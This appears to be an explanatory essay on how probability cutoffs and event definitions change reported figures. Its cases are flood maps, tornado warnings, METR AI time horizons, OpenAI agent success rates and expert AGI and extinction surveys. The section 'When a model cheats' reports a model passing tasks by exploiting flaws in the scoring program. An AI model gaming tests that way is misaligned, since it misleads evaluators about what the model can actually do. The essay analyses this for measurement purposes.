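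However, premiums can take years to reflect the flood risk. The programme generally limits increases on existing policies to 18% a year, so a premium that is a third of the full price would take seven years to reach it. Owners outside the zone who never ask for a quote won't see a price at all.

The duty to buy flood insurance is still yes-or-no. In September 2025 FloodSmart still tied it to the zone, and the federal definition of the zone still uses a 1% threshold. Craig Poulton, who runs a private insurer and often criticises the federal programme, told Insurance Journal that this sends owners contradictory messages. The programme may quote an owner outside the zone $1,750 a year, which implies a real danger, while the map implies that they don't need insurance. He also objects that people inside the zone have to buy insurance when others with the same or greater risk do not.

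Administrators can reasonably reply to Poulton that a bank clerk can check an address against a line in a few minutes and reach the same answer as any other clerk. The line treats everyone on the same side alike, leaves little room for bargaining and gives a court something definite to enforce. A rule based on each building's average loss would be fairer to people with different risks, but it would need more data and cause more disputes about their quality. Any duty that people either have or don't have also needs a cutoff, even if officials base it on dollars instead of probability.

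TMAC accepts that FEMA could calculate detailed probabilities and still publish a single 1% line for legal purposes alongside graded maps. Places that want more protection can choose a lower cutoff. California, for example, requires cities and counties in the Sacramento and San Joaquin valleys to deal with floods that have a 0.5% annual chance before they approve building behind urban levees.

The council's survey gives some support for change. Respondents expected graded data to be 19% more useful for managing flood risk than the current maps, though many worried about how the change would affect their daily work. Engineers, flood-plain managers and land-use officials participated most. The council hoped to hear more from lenders, estate agents and insurers, who would have to apply a new system to individual houses.

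### Maps of a coming flood

A forecast map carries no legal duties, so its makers are freer to show probabilities. The cutoff can change such a map a great deal. In simulations of a very large flood on the Duero River at Zamora, Spain, the flooded area was 121 hectares at the 95% confidence level, 314 at 50% and 443 at 5%. A single run with fixed inputs gave 263 hectares. About a quarter of the simulated floods covered between 135 and 190 hectares and about half covered more than 320, so even the map at the 50% level resembled few of them.

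The shape of the land also affects how much the choice of cutoff changes a flood map. Along the flat Qu'Appelle River in Canada, much of the valley floor flooded in nearly every simulation, even with a peak flow 40% below that of the 2011 flood. So two mapmakers with different cutoffs would agree about most of that valley.

NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has been extending its wet-or-dry flood forecast maps to the whole country. Giardino (2026), in slides about the project, traces the demand for these maps to Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. Official forecasts then covered river levels at about 3,600 points, and a Houston emergency official said the city could not wait another five to ten years for maps. Full coverage was due in 2026. For a city in that position, a wet-or-dry map now may well be more useful than a probabilistic one several years later.

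NOAA's National Weather Service publishes several versions of these maps. One uses the highest river level in the official five-day forecast, and another uses the highest in a national computer model. Where the two differ, a careful reader can tell that the edge of the flood is uncertain, but not how likely each version is. A Weather Service handbook also lists forecasts of the probability of high water. An official could learn from these that a river is likely to rise, but not which streets it will reach.

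Baruah proposes to fill this gap by combining successive forecast maps and lists several ways to weight them. Suppose the last five forecasts for a street, from oldest to newest, were dry, dry, wet, wet and wet. A simple average gives a 60% chance of flooding. If each forecast counts twice as much as the one before it, the chance is about 90%. With a 70% cutoff, the first method labels the street dry and the second labels it wet.

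Neither figure is necessarily calibrated. Successive forecasts share the same model and much of the same data, so five of them provide less evidence than five independent forecasts would. Baruah plans to test the methods against a large set of benchmark flood maps but has not yet reported results. The test matters because an overconfident ensemble, like the one Sallam and colleagues built, can produce a probability map almost as sharp as a binary one.

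### False alarms and tornado deaths

Tornado warnings show that a low cutoff can produce many false alarms. About three in four American tornado warnings are false. If forecasters are calibrated, the average probability behind their warnings is therefore about 25%, and if they apply one cutoff consistently, it can't be higher than that average.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether false alarms make later tornadoes deadlier. They compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with more and fewer false alarms, adjusting for other differences. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The benefit of earlier warnings was about as large as the harm from false alarms, so they concluded that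 the weather service probably couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

Surveys of how people respond to tornado warnings have given mixed results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although their impressions of the false alarm ratio didn't match the real one. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

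Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which is an advantage over surveys that depend on what people report about themselves. But casualty records don't show whether victims ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that the adjustments missed. People also have a poor idea of their local false-alarm ratio, which makes it less clear how the ratio could affect their decisions. They might still respond to a few memorable false alarms without being able to estimate how common false alarms are.

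The disagreement affects the choice of cutoff. Suppose that sheltering unnecessarily does a community 1 unit of harm and missing a tornado does 99. The best cutoff is then 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If each false alarm also weakens the response to later warnings, adding 4 units of harm, the cutoff rises to 5/(5 + 99), or about 5%. If the south-eastern survey is right that false alarms don't weaken the response, the cutoff stays at 1%.

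## AI task success measured at 50% and 80%

An evaluator can give an AI system the same task several times and count how often it succeeds, which isn't possible with a one-time event such as a tornado striking a town. METR uses such counts to estimate time horizons, measuring a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to do it. A system's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. This can be more than ten times as long as the same system's 80% horizon.

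### From human working times to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method with four steps.

1. Skilled professionals do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.
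2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On this scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from four to eight.
4. METR finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, which makes human time a useful scale. The scale measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system would take, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

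If t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and P is the chance of success, the curve is

P / (1 − P) = (h / t)ᵇ

The left side is the odds of success, and b determines how quickly those odds fall as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

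(289 / 27)ᵇ = 4, which gives b = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.58

Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.5. The table uses the same curve for other success rates.

| Required chance of success | Longest task on the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task. The label for that task is "can" with a 50% cutoff and "cannot" with an 80% cutoff.

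A time horizon loses less information than a yes-or-no label for a single task because it can grow gradually as a system improves. Much of that advantage disappears if a reader restates the horizon as "Opus 4.5 can do tasks of up to five hours", which leaves out the success rate.

### Why the curve is a poor guide to high reliability

METR hasn't measured the 7 minutes or the 7 seconds in the table. A logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, its position and slope, which must describe success on both very short and very long tasks. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR, warns that the 80% horizon is therefore not fully independent of the 50% horizon. If a new model improves only on long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at short tasks.

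This makes the 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 harder to interpret. The Decoder noted that older models had done about as well at 80%, and concluded that the new model was mainly better at longer tasks. That may be true, but the shape of the curve could also have hidden some improvement on shorter ones.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with longer ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also did better under proper scoring rules on data left out of the fit.

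The 80% and 90% horizons for Opus 4.5 both fall within this flat stretch. If a model succeeds almost equally often on 7-minute and 27-minute tasks, a small change in its success rate can move its horizon a long way. Its 90% horizon could be far from 7 minutes, and checking this would require more data on tasks of about that length.

The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. A system with a 99% success rate would fail only about three. The share of broken or unfairly scored tasks would have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were impossible, even a perfect system would succeed only 98% of the time and its 99% horizon would be zero.

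The 50% horizon is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes such intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks at random and refitting the curve. The author says he has no idea whether the true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With a 50% cutoff, a three-hour task is labeled "can" based on the central estimate, but the label would be "cannot" if the true horizon were near the bottom of the interval.

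The 50% horizon became harder to measure as models began to solve the hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Without enough tasks that the model fails, METR can't tell at what task length the model's success rate drops below half.

### What an average of 50% hides

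A 50% success rate could mean that a system has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the other half. METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fall between the two. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

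The difference matters to someone who can check the work and let the system try again. If the system had an even chance on every task, two independent attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time. If it always succeeded on half the tasks and always failed on the rest, a second attempt would add nothing. With GPT-5's pattern, and an even chance on the third of tasks with mixed results, a second attempt would raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 58%.

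A user who knew which third a task belonged to could decide what to delegate much better than one who knew only its length, by giving GPT-5 the tasks it always completes and keeping the ones it always fails. A single cutoff on the average would give all three groups the same label.

An average over different kinds of work hides even more variation. METR reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Someone who reads "two-hour horizon" as applying to office work in general could therefore be far off.

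### The argument over using 50%

METR avoids using a very high success rate mainly for practical reasons. Measuring a horizon at that rate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks or small choices about method could greatly change the result. METR can measure a 50% horizon using tasks with a good mix of successes and failures.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI progress, has objected that a 50% horizon does not indicate whether a system is reliable. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

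The reply is reasonable if the question is how quickly AI systems are improving, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what a system can reliably do now. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is 3.4 doublings longer than the 80% one, so if both doubled every four months, the 80% horizon would take about 14 months to reach the 50% horizon's current length. The similar trends are also weaker evidence than they appear, because METR reads both horizons from the same two-parameter curve.

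The METR author agrees that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task, and says that some tasks need a success rate above 98%. Under the cost-loss rule, the required rate can vary widely. Suppose a successful attempt saves an engineer four hours. If setting up and checking each attempt takes 10 minutes, and the check catches every failure, delegating saves time on average when the chance of success is above 10/240, or about 4%. If nobody can check the work and a failure takes 200 hours to repair, the chance of success must be above 200/204, or about 98%.

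For the first engineer a 50% cutoff is far too strict, and for the second it is far too lenient.

### Are the tasks and human times realistic?

Critics also doubt that METR's tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of them contrived and argues that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. He points to features that METR itself lists as unrealistic: a program can score every task, none involves working with or competing against others, and few punish mistakes.

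METR accepts much of this. Its contractors know little about the project before they start, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced colleague could. METR also found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

Errors in the human times have less effect on the trend if they apply equally to all tasks. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would be the same. Errors that affect mainly the long tasks are more serious, because they would distort the horizons of the newest models most. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR says people had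 been timed on only five of those 31, and it relied on estimates for the rest.

OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance software jobs. The METR author had expected price to be a decent substitute for an engineer's hours, and says he doesn't know why there was no correlation.

### OpenAI's record on its own research tasks

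OpenAI has published success rates for work that its own researchers gave to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A 50% cutoff turns every figure in the table into "cannot". The agents' success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, but a reader who saw only the labels would conclude that nothing had changed.

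The success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring model training, 35% for launching training runs, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. None of these types of work would be labeled "can" at an 80% cutoff, though monitoring would miss it by one percentage point.

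METR gives each system a collection of self-contained tasks and times people on most of them, while OpenAI looks at the tasks its researchers chose to delegate and estimates how long a person would have taken. OpenAI's tasks are more realistic, but they can change from month to month. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays the company's warning that researchers may have delegated different work as the models improved.

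A change in the mix of tasks that researchers delegate could move the average success rate across a cutoff without any change in the agents' ability. Suppose that agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the average is 52%. If they become more ambitious and make 70% of the tasks coding, the average falls to 41%, and a 50% cutoff changes the label from "can" to "cannot".

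The success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. TechRadar describes the November figures as the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If agents complete 30 out of 100 tasks but need help with 16 of those, the success rate is 30% if helped tasks count and 14% if they don't.

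Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the company data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI systems can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

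A rough calculation from OpenAI's table shows how much his conclusion depends on using 80%. It places each success rate at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), then draws a logistic curve through the two points for each month.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied doubling time | 5 months | 19 months |

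Progress looks almost as fast as in METR's tests when success is measured at 50%, but very slow at 80%. The 80% figures deserve much less confidence because they extend a curve based on tasks of two to eight hours down to about 15 minutes, the kind of extrapolation METR warns against. Still, the calculation shows that trends at 50% and 80% don't have to match, although METR, in its reply to Marcus, assumes they do.

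Differences in working speed explain part of the gap that Naam describes. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The remaining gap is still a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI. METR itself warns against that reading, so Naam's evidence is a stronger objection to using the chart that way than to the measurements.

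### Longer tasks and harder judgements

By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed, and it marked any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new collection of tasks includes some that are estimated to take humans much longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

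*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, slightly shorter than the four months in earlier reports. These figures are second-hand, and the label "can finish" is incomplete without a success rate. If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and success falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be a little under four hours.

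The models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are hard to place on a scale of human working time, since a task can be short and still need good judgement. They also suggest that a week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers may not apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

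### When a model cheats

A time horizon can depend heavily on the event definition, which here is what counts as success. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Cheating means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in four of ten attempts, cheats in two and fails in four. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if they are left out and 60% if they count as successes. Differences of this size can change the horizon by a large factor near the middle of a fairly flat curve.

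Counting cheats as failures makes sense for a user who needs the work done. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities may care more about what the model could do if it tried, and would want to see the results under each way of counting cheats.

### Smooth progress that looks sudden

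Scoring each task as pass or fail can also make steady progress look abrupt. The table repeats the five-step job's calculation for a 20-step task in which a single mistake ruins the result.

| Chance at each step | Average steps completed correctly | Chance that all 20 are correct | Label with a 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% | Cannot |
| 90% | 18 | 12% | Cannot |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | Cannot |
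| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | Can |

The average number of correct steps rises from 16 to 19.8, while the chance of finishing the whole task rises from almost nothing to 82%. The label then turns that second rise into a single jump. Someone following the labels would see no progress until shortly before the system became fairly good at the task.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported that some abilities appeared suddenly and unpredictably in larger language models. Schaeffer and colleagues looked again at arithmetic problems on which GPT-3 models seemed to show such a jump. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing models by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

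Later work supports a narrower version of the claim. In 2024 Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain point, even with smooth scores, so partial credit doesn't remove every jump. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict partly because it depends on the probability a model gives to particular wrong answers as well as to the right one.

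A jump caused by strict scoring can still matter in practice. A program that is 95% correct may be useless to a customer who needs it to run until the last mistakes are fixed. Forecasters who want to predict when that will happen need the success rate at each step, while a customer deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how often it finishes the whole job.

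## Expert surveys and forecast dates for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It will arrive at most once, so nobody can measure its chances with repeated trials. The year in a headline such as "AGI by 2047" is usually a forecaster's median date.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research project AI Impacts. If science continues undisrupted, their combined forecast gives machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A government that prepares at a 10% chance would therefore have to be ready 20 years before one that waits for 50%, and it could not use the headline year of 2047 as its deadline.

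### Why 2050 falls short of even odds

Some median dates also depend on a condition that readers may miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. The institute asked its panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. The institute's heading mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without repeating the condition.

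Multiplying by 80% removes the condition.

| Date | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so a reader with a 50% cutoff would label "AGI by 2050" as "no". If the chance rises in a straight line between the second and third rows, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

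The 40% is approximate because multiplying the medians of two sets of answers doesn't always give the same result as multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median. An example with three made-up experts shows how much the two results can differ.

| | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert B | 30% | 50% | 15% |
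| Expert C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

The medians in the first two columns match the institute's results, but the median overall chance is 16%. To get the right figure, the institute would have to multiply each expert's own answers before taking the median.

The event definition is also demanding. The AI system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a system that does most office work adequately should expect AGI sooner.

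In another heading, the institute says experts predict that AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The 80% is the AI's success rate, and the date is again a median, so the median expert gives only an even chance that AI will be this reliable by then. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, gave a median date of 2028, and the public gave 2037.

In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that these percentages were not the probabilities of the three scenarios, and the institute corrected its report. An expert who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" may be equally sure that "rapid" will lose the vote. The AGI question avoids this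 problem by asking for the probability that more than half will agree.

### How the question changes the date

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016 and asks about timing in two ways. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents gave the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

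Consistent forecasters would give the same dates whether a survey fixes the probability or the number of years. Someone who expects a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take to reach a 50% chance, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. In practice, people asked about fixed years tend to give lower probabilities, which imply later dates. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves from both groups. The published median date is the year in which this average crosses 50%, and it may not match any particular expert's date.

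How the event is defined matters much more. The survey asks some people when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to take over every *occupation*.

| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

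The gap is hard to explain, since occupations consist of tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people and then sit largely unused for generations. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, although differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. A journalist could use the same survey to report that AI will match humans by 2042 or not until 2098. The five-year change since the previous survey attracted more attention than this 56-year gap, though it is far smaller.

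AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the two questions from the 2023 survey and recommends reporting a range. Experts give full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The paper also gives a shorter version, that full automation will "most likely" become feasible between those years, but this is less useful because it leaves out the 20% chance on each side.

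### "At least a 10% chance"

The most widely quoted result from the 2023 survey is that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

That sentence contains a probability cutoff (10%) and an event definition ("outcomes as bad as human extinction"). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one version of the question, which covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects people to survive but permanently lose control of their future could answer 60% to this question and 1% to a question about extinction alone.

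The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Five made-up answers, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, have the same median and mean. Of these five, 60% meet a 5% cutoff, 40% meet a 10% cutoff and 20% meet a 25% cutoff. All of these statistics are correct, but readers who each see a different one could form very different impressions of what the group believes.

TIME reported that a majority of the survey's respondents saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presented the median as a single forecast from all researchers and left out disempowerment. TIME's version is better because it makes clear that many respondents gave more than 5%.

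The versions of the question also differ enough to change the median answer. If 51% of respondents to one version gave 10% or more, that version's median must be at least 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* confirms that the median was 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the other.

In the 2024 survey, the median for the general question was 10%, up from 5%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents' use of round numbers may explain much of the difference. If people answer 5% or 10% but nothing in between, the median stays at 5% until half of them say 10% or more, then jumps to 10%. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A headline saying that researchers' fears had doubled would therefore exaggerate the change.

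### How the 10% changes in retelling

In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 48% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 researchers, of whom 738 responded, some only in part. In their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers believed there was a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct because they couldn't control AI. Harris and Raskin applied the answers of a minority to the whole field and mentioned only extinction. They kept 10% as a minimum, but that detail would be lost if someone shortened their claim to "AI researchers say there is a 10% chance of extinction".

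A similar change happened within one article in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade was over 10%. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), turned his lower limit into an estimate. The article's summary attributed the figure to "researchers" and changed the period to "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

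A lower limit such as "at least 10%" can cover very different views. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%.

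### The year in the title of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. The scenario describes how AI companies might automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. According to a note the group added to the scenario's website in November 2025, 2027 had been its *modal* year, meaning the single most likely one, and its members' medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 to be the group's median.

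Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 30%, and the median date is 2029. Writing a scenario about the most likely year is reasonable, since a story has to happen at a particular time, but the scenario's title alone doesn't tell readers whether its date is the most likely year or the median.

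Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 he gave a date of around 2030. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that he had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The word "delayed" makes a forecast sound like a schedule. A reader who thought his median had been 2027 would also think it had moved by three years instead of two.

The group has since moved its dates slightly in the other direction. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) reports that the group's timelines "got slightly shorter" and that it is somewhat more confident in them. It forecasts, among other events, the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. A company could have such a system well before superhuman AI, so comparing a date for one with an older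 date for the other could make the forecast appear to have changed when it had not.

How much a forecaster must change their mind to shift their median date also depends on how widely they spread their probability. In the made-up forecast above, 2029 has a 10% chance, so moving the median by a year requires a substantial revision. The institute's panel gives only about 20 percentage points to the 15 years between 2050 and 2065. If its probability of AGI by each year rose by four points, its median would move about three years earlier.

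The most likely outcome can be a misleading label for other forecasts too. The institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is "technology of the decade" and level 8 is "technology of the century". Experts gave level 8 an average probability of 35%, the highest of any level, but they also gave the two levels above it a combined 35%. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, while their average expected level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

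### Publishing two or three percentiles

A single date is easy to remember, to check when the year arrives, and to compare with other dates. For example, AI Impacts' 50% date for machines doing every task moved from 2061 in its first survey to 2042 in its latest.

A single missed median date is weak evidence about a forecaster, who gave the event a 50% chance of happening later. Even a long record in which half of the events happened by their median dates wouldn't show whether the forecaster spread the probability too widely or too narrowly.

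Reporting two more percentiles would help with this and still fit in a sentence. A forecaster's 20th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 20% chance of falling below. If they're calibrated, about six in ten outcomes should fall between their 20th and 80th percentiles. The institute could report "a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065". A reader with a 20% cutoff could then use the first date.

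In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, her median 24 hours and her 80th percentile 40 hours. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours.

By February she thought the range was much too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR had since estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, though only four of them on all six attempts. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

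Cotra's percentiles make it possible to see where the forecast went wrong. She had started from five hours and assumed two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, then raised her median to allow for faster progress. Her post shows what other doubling times would have implied:

| Trend used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
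| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Both of the faster trends lead past her 80th percentile, so she had given less than a 20% chance to results that would follow if recent progress simply continued. Her median of 24 hours alone wouldn't have shown this, because another forecaster with the same median could have had an 80th percentile of 100 hours.

A range doesn't guarantee that anyone can score the forecast, however. Two of Cotra's three percentiles were above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

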